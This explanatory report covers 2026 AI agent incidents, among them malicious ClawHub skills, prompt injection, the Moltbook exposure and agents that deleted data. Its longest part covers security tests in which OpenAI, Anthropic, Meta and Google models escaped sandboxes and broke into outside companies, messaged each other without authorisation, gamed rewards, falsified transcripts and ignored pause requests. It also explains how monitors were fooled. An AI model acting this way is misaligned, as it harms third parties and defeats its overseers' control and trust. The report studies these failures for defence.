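OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, consist mainly of written instructions for the agent, sometimes with program code. Users share them on a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill runs with all of the agent's permissions. Installing a malicious one therefore gives away complete control over the agent's identity, according to Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks.

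The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 add-ons on ClawHub around the start of February, with help from an OpenClaw agent. The researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. Koi found 341 malicious add-ons, 335 of which appeared to belong to one campaign that it named ClawHavoc. The campaign's add-ons posed as cryptocurrency tools, video downloaders and software updaters, and included instructions to first install another program, which was malware that could steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

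Publishing on ClawHub required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Nobody verified publishers' identities. The attackers also inflated their add-ons' download counts and ratings to rank them above legitimate ones. A researcher had already shown in January that download counts on ClawHub were a poor guide to an add-on's safety, when his deliberately poisoned add-on reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

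These reports count add-ons on a marketplace and not infected computers, so they do not show how many people lost data.

### Why estimates of malicious add-ons differ

Published figures for the share of bad add-ons on ClawHub range from under 8% to almost 47%:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 12% (341 of 2,857) | Malicious add-ons that Koi found in its first audit |
| Under 8% (824 of over 10,700) | Koi's updated count on 16 February |
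| About 17% | Add-ons that the security company Bitdefender judged malicious in a February sample |
| 36.82% of 3,984 | Add-ons with security flaws, some of them minor, on ClawHub and another marketplace |
| 46.8% | Add-ons flagged by ClawHub's own scanners in March |

Some of the difference comes from timing. Koi's count of malicious add-ons more than doubled in two weeks, but their share fell because the marketplace almost quadrupled in size. Copies also explain some of the difference, since many of the malicious add-ons in Bitdefender's sample seemed to be clones with slightly different names, according to the AI Incident Database's *OpenClaw* page. The security company Snyk, in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), confirmed 76 malicious add-ons by hand and counted republished copies separately, but did not have time to review everything its scanner flagged.

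The larger figures mostly count security flaws, such as a carelessly stored password, in add-ons whose developers may have meant no harm. People can overlook this distinction when they repeat a number. Holzbauer and colleagues report the 36.82% as a rate of lesser flaws, while *SoK* (2026) gives a "malicious-skill rate" of 36.8%, apparently from the same study.

Scanners blur the distinction further because most of their warnings mean only that an add-on looks suspicious. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) examined ClawHub's scan results from June 2026. The scanner based on a language model had labelled 22,862 add-ons suspicious and only one malicious. Three scanners had assessed the same 61,990 add-ons. They disagreed about 23,702 of these, and only 446 were flagged by all three.

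*MalSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless add-ons. VirusTotal, which looks mainly for known signs of malware, caught 21.6% of the malicious add-ons and wrongly flagged 4 harmless ones. A scanner called Sentry caught 98.4% but wrongly flagged 937 harmless ones. Scanners that use a language model to infer an add-on's purpose can recognise a harmful request in ordinary prose, but they also flag some harmless add-ons that need to run commands or use passwords.

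These error rates can produce very different estimates of how much of the same marketplace is malicious. If 300 of 10,000 add-ons were malicious, or 3%, Sentry would flag about 295 of them at the rates in the test. It would also flag about 2,272 harmless ones, bringing the total to 26% of the marketplace, and nearly nine in ten of its warnings would be false alarms. VirusTotal would flag about 65 malicious add-ons and 10 harmless ones, or less than 1% of the marketplace.

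Holzbauer and colleagues tried to filter out false alarms by examining the software project around each flagged add-on. Of 2,887 cases, only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. However, they left out ClawHub, where the known campaign took place, because its add-ons came without a surrounding project. An attacker could also build a convincing project around a malicious add-on. The result is good evidence that scanners flag too many harmless add-ons, but it does not show what share of ClawHub's add-ons are malicious.

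Koi's 12% is the most informative figure for the start of February because the audit covered the whole marketplace and a researcher checked each finding. It could still be too low if the audit missed some malicious add-ons. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a count by another security company, Antiy, of at least 1,184 malicious add-ons from twelve accounts by 5 February. Koi's total was still lower eleven days later, so the two companies must have counted differently.

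### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and comment, opened on 27 January 2026. Its name came from OpenClaw's earlier name, but the two projects had no formal connection. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, wrote on X that he "didn't write one line of code" for the site and that AI had built it from his vision, according to Business Insider's *Researchers hacked Moltbook's database in under 3 minutes* (2026).

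On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site's public code contained a database key. Publishing the key is normal for this type of database, provided the developer also sets rules for which records each visitor may see. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave access to the whole database.

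The database held about 1.5 million access tokens, which would have let an outsider post as any agent on the site, and about 35,000 email addresses. It also held 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which included keys to users' OpenAI accounts. Wiz does not fully explain the email figure. It mentions records for 17,000 owners and another 29,631 addresses from people who had signed up for a future product, which add up to more than 35,000, perhaps because some people were in both groups.

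The records also contradicted Moltbook's claim to have 1.5 million agents acting on their own. On average, each human owner had about 88 of them, and the site had no way to check whether an agent or a person had written a post.

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC. Moltbook's first fix, at 23:29, protected the tables that held tokens and owners' addresses. Outsiders could still edit posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing one. After further fixes, Moltbook closed the last known gap at 01:00, less than three hours after the report. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same problem independently. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had misused the data.

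Wiz blames the speed of building software with AI, since current tools do not set access rules for developers. But programmers forgot such rules long before AI wrote code. In his remark, Schlicht said that AI wrote the site but did not say whether anyone reviewed its security before the launch. A reviewer who tried to read the database without logging in would have found the problem.

### Which failures were specific to AI

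Imagining the same system with a conventional program in place of the language model can help separate new failures from old ones. Moltbook's database would have been just as open, OpenClaw's control pages would still have been reachable, and owners would still have been running outdated versions. Most of the ClawHavoc add-ons relied on an even older trick, disguising malware as something useful so that people would install it.

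Prompt injection does not pass this test, because a conventional mail program does not follow requests written in the messages it displays. OpenClaw's failure to separate a user's commands from web text in its memory also matters mainly because a language model may act on either. Add-ons have a similar weakness, because their instructions can be harmful without containing malicious code, so scanners that look for signs of known malware miss many harmful add-ons.

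MITRE argues that systems such as OpenClaw create entirely new routes for attack. Holzbauer and colleagues see mostly familiar problems with shared software, such as abandoned projects that a stranger can take over. They found 121 add-ons at risk of such takeovers on two other marketplaces. Both views fit the evidence, since an old mistake can have new consequences when an agent is involved. Someone who could edit posts on an ordinary forum might deface it or mislead its readers, but on Moltbook the same person could have put hidden instructions in front of thousands of agents, some with access to their owners' email.

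It is therefore reasonable to trust other agents somewhat less after the Copilot attack. Moltbook's missing rules are a reason to distrust Moltbook, and perhaps other hastily built sites, but they are weak evidence about whether language models can resist manipulation.

### Damage without an attacker

Excessive permissions are dangerous even when nobody is trying to misuse them. The AI Incident Database lists the case of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, whose OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete her emails despite her commands to stop. Another entry concerns an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that was booking gym classes for its user. The agent found an ordinary access flaw in the gym's booking system that let it cancel other members' reservations. It tested the flaw without being asked, removed someone from a waiting list, and could not put them back.

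In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, with records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin wrote on X that he had told the agent to make no further changes. The agent then incorrectly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

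Lemkin's order to change nothing was only text in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to delete the data. Masad addressed the permission by separating the databases, so an agent that ignores an instruction during development can destroy test data but not customers' records.

A 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025 led to a dispute about whether to blame an AI tool or excessive permissions. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a system, and that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the system's environment. Amazon replied that the outage had affected only one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region. It blamed user error, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and argued that any developer tool or manual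 action could have caused the same problem.

Amazon is right that permissions were a cause, but the AI may also have been one. Without the extra rights, the deletion would have failed no matter who or what had requested it. If the engineer had worked with the same rights but without Kiro, the outage would have happened only if the engineer had decided to delete the environment. A person could have made that decision, as Amazon says, but an experienced engineer might have been much less likely to.

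Amazon could support its explanation by comparing how many outages agents and engineers with the same permissions cause per change they make. Its public reply did not include this comparison, but it announced that a second person would now have to review access to live systems, which would help guard against mistakes by both agents and engineers.

Access rights and AI are also harder to separate than Amazon's reply suggests, because whether permissions are too broad depends partly on who holds them. A company might reasonably let a senior engineer delete a live system, relying on that person to ask a colleague first. The same permission becomes excessive when an agent inherits it without that caution.

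## Failures in training and testing with safeguards switched off

Developers sometimes test how well a new model can hack by switching off some of its safeguards, giving it a target and relying on a sandbox to contain it. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests.

### Why developers switch safeguards off

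Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking exercises, but its trained refusals and a filter on its output stop it in 50 of those. In a test with every safeguard running, it scores 10, which is a fair measure of what an ordinary customer could do with it. But someone who bypassed the safeguards or stole the weights would have a model that scores 60. A developer who saw only the lower score might release the model with too little protection.

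OpenAI and Anthropic therefore run such tests without the classifiers that detect and block dangerous activity in their products. The sandbox then has to provide most of the protection. If safeguards stop 99 of every 100 harmful actions, and a sandbox independently stops 99 of every 100 that remain, one in 10,000 gets out, compared with one in 100 without the safeguards. The sandbox also has more harmful actions to contain, because the test tells the agent to attack something.

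By spring 2026, developers had signs that sandboxes might not contain their models. Fortune (2026) recounts two cases. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model, told to try to break out of a sandbox with no internet connection, had succeeded and emailed a researcher. In May, OpenAI said that an internal model had bypassed its sandbox's restrictions and posted test results on GitHub instead of in the internal Slack channel it had been told to use.

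### Early warnings at OpenAI

The OpenAI incident began during training, about two months before the intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, often without internet access. Agents still needed to install software, so the company let them use Artifactory, a package service that fetched software from the internet and stored copies. Many sandboxes shared this service and used the same login.

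On 12 May, an agent whose training task depended on a missing file left a note in the package service asking other agents for it, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. By 26 May, agents were also reaching the internet through a flaw in the service. An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet access around that time, but the activity continued.

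In June, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve hidden text. On 26 June, agents taking the test gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning of its research network. The staff on call traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

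A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Responders discovered that someone had taken it over. They removed the agents' access, fixed the flaws they knew about and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The on-call staff had seen it eight days earlier.

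### The intrusion and its disclosure

By 8 July, agents had found another route to the internet through the rebuilt service and set up a new message board. On 10 July, one agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts, which someone had accidentally left in a public dataset, and shared them on the board. The next day, agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access in several groups of servers.

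Two models took part. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, accounted for most of the activity. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers but ran in the test with reduced safeguards.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know whose they were. The agents' safeguards had been off during the attack. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police. When it tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged actions with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, which it ran on its own computers.

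OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had gained control of a group of the company's research servers. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of these credentials, and the match connected the two investigations. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

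OpenAI released its detailed account on 26 August. On the same day, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. The three had spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, which bears on how independent the investigation was.

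### The scale and the harm

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which is no more than 3.5% of the total if OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents.

The agents had some central direction, though less than Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) suggests when it describes them as a sprawling hierarchy under a boss. One agent posted about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point worked on tasks that came from it, directly or through others. Agents sometimes ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way.

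The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. In July, OpenAI believed that they were after the answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours, days before the attack. But the published description of ExploitGym mentioned a second check, on whether an agent had found the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

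The harm to Hugging Face was serious but limited. According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for its cloud accounts and its internal messaging system. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. It had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

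When Hugging Face made its announcement, it did not yet know whether the attack had affected customers' data. OpenAI later reported that agents had downloaded a private file from one user's account and copied other private test data into public datasets. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents also took over a program that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal. Modal said that its own platform remained secure. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

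### A shared service as a way out

The sandboxes blocked direct internet access but allowed requests to a service that had internet access. Nothing reliably checked what agents asked that service to do, so the sandboxes did not provide complete mediation. OpenAI closed one indirect route in early July, and agents found another in the same service within days.

The package service also connected agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "least common mechanism" is that systems should share as little as possible between users, because anything shared can carry information from one to another. Giving each agent its own package service would have used more computing resources, but other agents could not have read notes left there.

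The agents also had more access than they needed, which violated the principle of least privilege. They needed permission to read packages in order to install software, but they could also leave material in the service for others to find. Because they shared access, hundreds of agents could use what one had discovered, including agents that started days later. Wijk and colleagues found that the group achieved things no agent could have managed alone.

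The monitoring tool, by contrast, worked and raised an alert on 27 June, but OpenAI had no rule that such an alert must stop a test until someone understands it. Stopping the test that day would have given staff two weeks to investigate before the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers.

### Infrastructure mistake or misaligned behaviour

People who agree on these facts disagree about what went wrong. The computer scientist Newport blames OpenAI's sloppiness. He argues that ExploitGym agents are supposed to get round restrictions and break into servers, so the incident revealed no "rogue" agent and no surprising new capability. If he is right, OpenAI mainly needs better sandboxes.

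Others see misalignment, meaning that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the episode a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. On this view, the tendency comes from training, and a better sandbox would not remove it.

The relevant kind of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes whatever preceded a high score more likely. If the program checks only the result, it also rewards cheating it doesn't detect. When OpenAI published a timeline in early August, the software developer Willison (2026) suspected that the most important fact about the incident was that the behaviour had begun while OpenAI was still training the model.

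OpenAI's later findings support him. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common over a training run that helped produce the research model, as did serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents.

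Impossible tasks made the problem worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. Some of the unsolved tasks were impossible because the flaw they specified could not be used to do what the task required. This was a mistake in the test, but it had this effect only because the agents rarely gave up.

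The best evidence against Newport's view is the agents' chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning steps that models like these write out before they act. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." It waited until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, then treated that post as permission. Other agents read the same board, called the attack unethical and refused to join. So the instructions did not simply require an attack on Hugging Face, and at least some agents produced text that reflected this.

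A chain of thought is imperfect evidence of why a model acts. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI maintains that none of the falsification attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Hugging Face had its own logs of the attack, so the evidence for the main events does not come from these transcripts alone.

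OpenAI's emphasis shifted from security to alignment over the summer. In July, it described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test and wrote mostly about security, though it mentioned a need for better alignment. In August, it called the incident a "warning shot" and named four patterns of misalignment: cheating for reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals.

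The open route explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, and training helps explain why they kept going after some had noted that this was outside their task. A sealed sandbox would have prevented the intrusion, and models that stop when a task cannot be done probably would have too. If OpenAI had fixed only the sandbox, its safety would have depended on never leaving another gap.

### Whether the usual safeguards would have worked

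OpenAI states that the safeguards on its products would have detected the activity. It offers several pieces of evidence, all from its own experiments after the incident:

- Its product classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as dangerous.
- With the standing instructions and scaffolding of its products, models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold.
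- A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each test run that OpenAI checked.
- Its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

The classifiers are the least relevant safeguard because they would also have flagged the hacking that the test permitted, so OpenAI could not have left them on and still measured what it wanted to measure. The other safeguards are more useful because they can, at least in principle, distinguish an attack on the test's target from an attack on anyone else. OpenAI could have kept monitoring on without affecting the agents' scores.

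The hundredfold drop also makes it harder to blame training. The tendency was strong under the test's sparse instructions and much weaker under fuller ones, so it was not a fixed property of the model.

These results may somewhat overstate how well the monitors work. OpenAI describes some of the experiments as preliminary, and it had adjusted its monitors for the review to find the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and no one did on 27 June.

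### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. In each test, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked to find a flag on another machine. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were connected to the internet, so Claude could reach it without breaking out of a sandbox.

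Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of an exercise. In four runs, it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic did not mention any deletions in its July account, but added in its September assessment that the model had deleted records. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

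Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site most people use to install Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

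An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In July, Anthropic considered these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It noted cautiously that only the newest of the three models had stopped. By 9 September, the company had changed its position and found two forms of misalignment, recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that justifies continuing. It also regretted relying on Claude's statements about its own beliefs.

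The change followed experiments in which researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and altered the evidence available to them. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour until it was unambiguous, at which point the model stopped. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model continued its attack in most of the repeated runs, so its original decision to stop may have been luck, which weakens the hopeful comparison from July.

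Anthropic also tested which safeguards would have helped. The classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three attacks, and the automatic checks in its coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. OpenAI's confidence in such monitoring may therefore be unwarranted for a model that misreads its situation and gives persuasive reasons for its actions.

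The September assessment included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic's first search had missed it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that is not among these four. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model had internet access by design in this test, so the failure was not in a control meant to keep it offline.

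### Meta, Google and a common supplier

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had also hacked another company during testing. In a statement to CNN quoted by Willison, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given the model internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited a person familiar with the matter who said the model had changed the company's internal systems. Meta declined to give NPR (2026) more details about what the model had done.

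CNN's report likened Meta's error to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the incidents at Meta and Anthropic, where configuration errors left internet access open, from OpenAI's, where agents exploited an unknown flaw to get out of their test environment. Irregular told NPR that the route to the real internet had been easy to find.

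Google's case became public in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini models had broken into three companies' servers in May, which Google confirmed. Irregular had run this test too, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), and the models reportedly took no information. In the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accuses Google of keeping quiet for months.

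All four of Anthropic's incidents, as well as Meta's and Google's, involved Irregular's environments. This shared supplier weakens the evidence that the developers made the same mistake independently. The cases show that a fault at one supplier can affect several developers, each of which could have checked the connection before the test. In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable and asked for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations.

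### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported four kinds of unintended behaviour in the company's tests and its own everyday use of Claude. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that was behind a fee or an access token, and got round limits on its tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier four cases.

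An agent that breaks into a server during a hacking test is at least doing the kind of thing its instructions describe. It is harder to explain submitting a form or avoiding a fee that way, so these cases matter for the dispute over causes. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic had responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

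### Comparing the disclosures

The delay in the table is the time from the event to the developer's first public account, unless another organisation is named. "Unclear" means that the public accounts discussed here are inconclusive.

| Case | Missing control | Harm | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July | Isolation that covered shared services; a rule for stopping tests after an alert | Commands run on 41 servers; credentials, code and some private data taken | Hugging Face; OpenAI later identified its own agents | 5 days (Hugging Face), 10 days (OpenAI) |
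| Claude Opus 4.6, early version, January | Closed internet connection | Break-ins at outside organisations | Anthropic, in August | About 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed internet connection | Credentials and live data taken, records deleted | Anthropic, in July | Up to about 4 months |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed internet connection | Malicious package run on 15 systems; a security company breached | PyPI's systems removed the package; Anthropic found the cause in July | Up to about 4 months |
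| Anthropic's research model | Closed internet connection | One company's application breached | Anthropic, in July | Up to about 4 months |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed internet connection | One company breached, its systems reportedly changed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google's Gemini, May | Closed internet connection | Three companies breached, reportedly without loss of data | Unclear | About 4 months |
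| Claude on real websites | Effective limits on which sites and actions were allowed | Minimal, according to Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear |

Anthropic says only that the earliest of its first three incidents happened in April, so the delay for the others may be shorter. The ten days for OpenAI are counted from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through the package service on 26 May, eight weeks before the public heard that they had been getting out. The public learned about the events of May only in August.

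Some long delays occurred because nobody had looked for the incident, not because a company was hiding it. Anthropic published its first three incidents six days after finding them, but it had not looked for them until OpenAI's announcement. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Such an incident can stay unknown indefinitely if neither the developer nor the victim is looking, and even a developer that searches can miss one, as Anthropic did in July.

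## How failures are recorded and what the counts show

An AI incident normally enters a public database only if somebody notices it, makes it public and submits it. Some incidents are missed at every step, so the databases hold an unknown fraction of all incidents.

### From an event to an entry

Incident 1542 in the AI Incident Database concerns Summer Yue, the Meta alignment director whose OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete her emails. The database dates the event to 23 February 2026, but its editors added the entry no earlier than May.

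Yue noticed in time to tell the agent to stop, but someone like Ruth might never notice that her assistant had deleted a few old messages. Companies can miss much more, including break-ins like those by Anthropic's models.

Not every failure that someone notices becomes public. Developers can keep quiet about failures in their own tests, although reporters sometimes find out. After the Hugging Face incident, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed case from May in which agents had hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Journalists also choose what to cover, and they are more likely to pick an AI safety expert who loses control of her agent than a case like Ruth's.

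Someone then has to submit the coverage to the database. Daniel Atherton, an editor there, told Time magazine that journalists cover only some incidents and that only some of those reach the database (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*).

The editors check that AI played a large enough part and merge all reports about the same event into one entry. An entry can therefore cover a very large or very small event. In mid-2026, the database gained one entry for Discord's automated moderation, which had reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and two for scammers who sent fake pictures of missing dogs to two Florida families. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that manual editing produces better records but is slow, and that the database favours English-language news and prominent cases.

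In the last step, the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the database's entries by cause, subject and severity. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified 10 incidents to provide a standard for judging the model. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models agreed with the labels the experts settled on after discussion at least as well as the experts had first agreed with each other. But because the experts often disagreed, this is a low standard, and the severity ratings are weak evidence of whether incidents are getting worse.

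The models did badly at assigning the EU AI Act's risk levels, with four of the eight scoring below chance. Rewritten instructions brought the best model up to the experts' level, but the researchers tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents they had used to write them.

### Four kinds of record

The main public records collect different things:

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker | MITRE ATLAS |
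|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Reports that people submit, mostly news | News in many languages, collected automatically | Entries in the AI Incident Database | Accounts of attacks, including researchers' demonstrations |
| Unit counted | One event, however many reports | Incidents found in the news | One database entry | One case study |
| Harm required | Actual or narrowly avoided | Actual harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | Same as the AI Incident Database | None |
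| Classification | Human editors | Software | A language model, using five sets of categories | The attacker's techniques |

A vulnerability that a researcher demonstrates without hurting anyone can therefore appear in ATLAS but does not belong in the OECD's incident count. Tay is in ATLAS because MITRE classes it as an attack.

Stanford HAI reports 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. The annual number had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326 a month. At that average rate, it would record about 3,900 a year, roughly 11 times the AI Incident Database's 2025 total.

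Adding these figures together would count many events more than once. OpenClaw's security problems, for example, appear in the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and MITRE's investigation. The MIT tracker adds no incidents, because it relabels entries already in the AI Incident Database.

Stanford HAI points out that the two main counts both show a sharp rise. Both depend on news coverage, so their agreement is weaker evidence that failures are increasing than agreement between independent counts would be. Atherton attributes part of the rise to closer media attention. If newspapers assign more reporters to AI, both counts will go up even if the number of failures stays the same.

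Much of the 55% rise in reported incidents also has little to do with learning agents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, and the share involving fraud and targeted manipulation grew every year from 2021 to 2025. A fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment is a more typical entry than an agent escaping from a laboratory.

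### Backlogs and editors' searches

The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), some describe recent events, while others came from working through old reports or searching for a particular kind of incident. The roundup warns against using the batch to measure how often harm occurs.

Such a search can affect the counts, as it did for Kosovo. Reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election led Atherton to look through local news for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 entries, about one in ten, concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Fourteen of these are among the 25 entries in the group for political influence operations. Without them, the group would have fallen from second-largest in the batch to around the middle. The search preserved cases that the international press had largely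 ignored, but it made the database a worse guide to where AI causes trouble because nobody did the same for Kosovo's neighbours.

The backlog also tends to make recent years seem to have had fewer incidents than they did, until the editors catch up. At least 47 of the 148 entries describe events from before 2026, including at least 37 from 2025 and one from 2020. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database keeps revising its figures for past years. If those 37 entries now count towards 2025, that year's total of 362 has already grown by about a tenth.

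The three-month summary also leaves out several notable incidents involving agents that happened or received more coverage near the end of July, because Atherton's team processed them after the cut-off. A reader who relied on the summary would have missed some of the most important cases for this subject.

### How many entries concern security

None of the summaries by Stanford HAI, Atherton or the MIT AI Risk Initiative gives a separate share for security failures. The closest group is Atherton's "agentic systems, cybersecurity, and operational misuse", which has 11 of the 148 entries, or 7%.

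That group combines different problems. In at least five cases, an AI system reportedly did something its operator had not intended, or an outsider tried to manipulate it. For example, someone got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens, and people used Meta's support chatbot to take over other users' Instagram accounts. At least three other cases involve criminals using AI, for instance to run a ransomware attack. A missing control in an AI system might explain the first five cases, but criminals can use AI to attack victims who don't use it themselves. Five out of 148 is about 3%, though other groups may also include security failures, especially the one for privacy.

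The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that no more than a few percent of recorded incidents in any year happened before a system's release. Failures during testing could be rare, but they are also the easiest to miss, because often only the developer can see them. Anthropic, for example, learned of its own cases only when it looked for them.

### More incidents, fewer per use

A count of incidents also says nothing about how often AI fails unless one knows how much people use it. The numbers in this example are invented:

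| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 200 | 300 | +50% |
| Tasks that agents carried out | 100 million | 200 million | +100% |
| Recorded incidents per million tasks | 2 | 1.5 | −25% |

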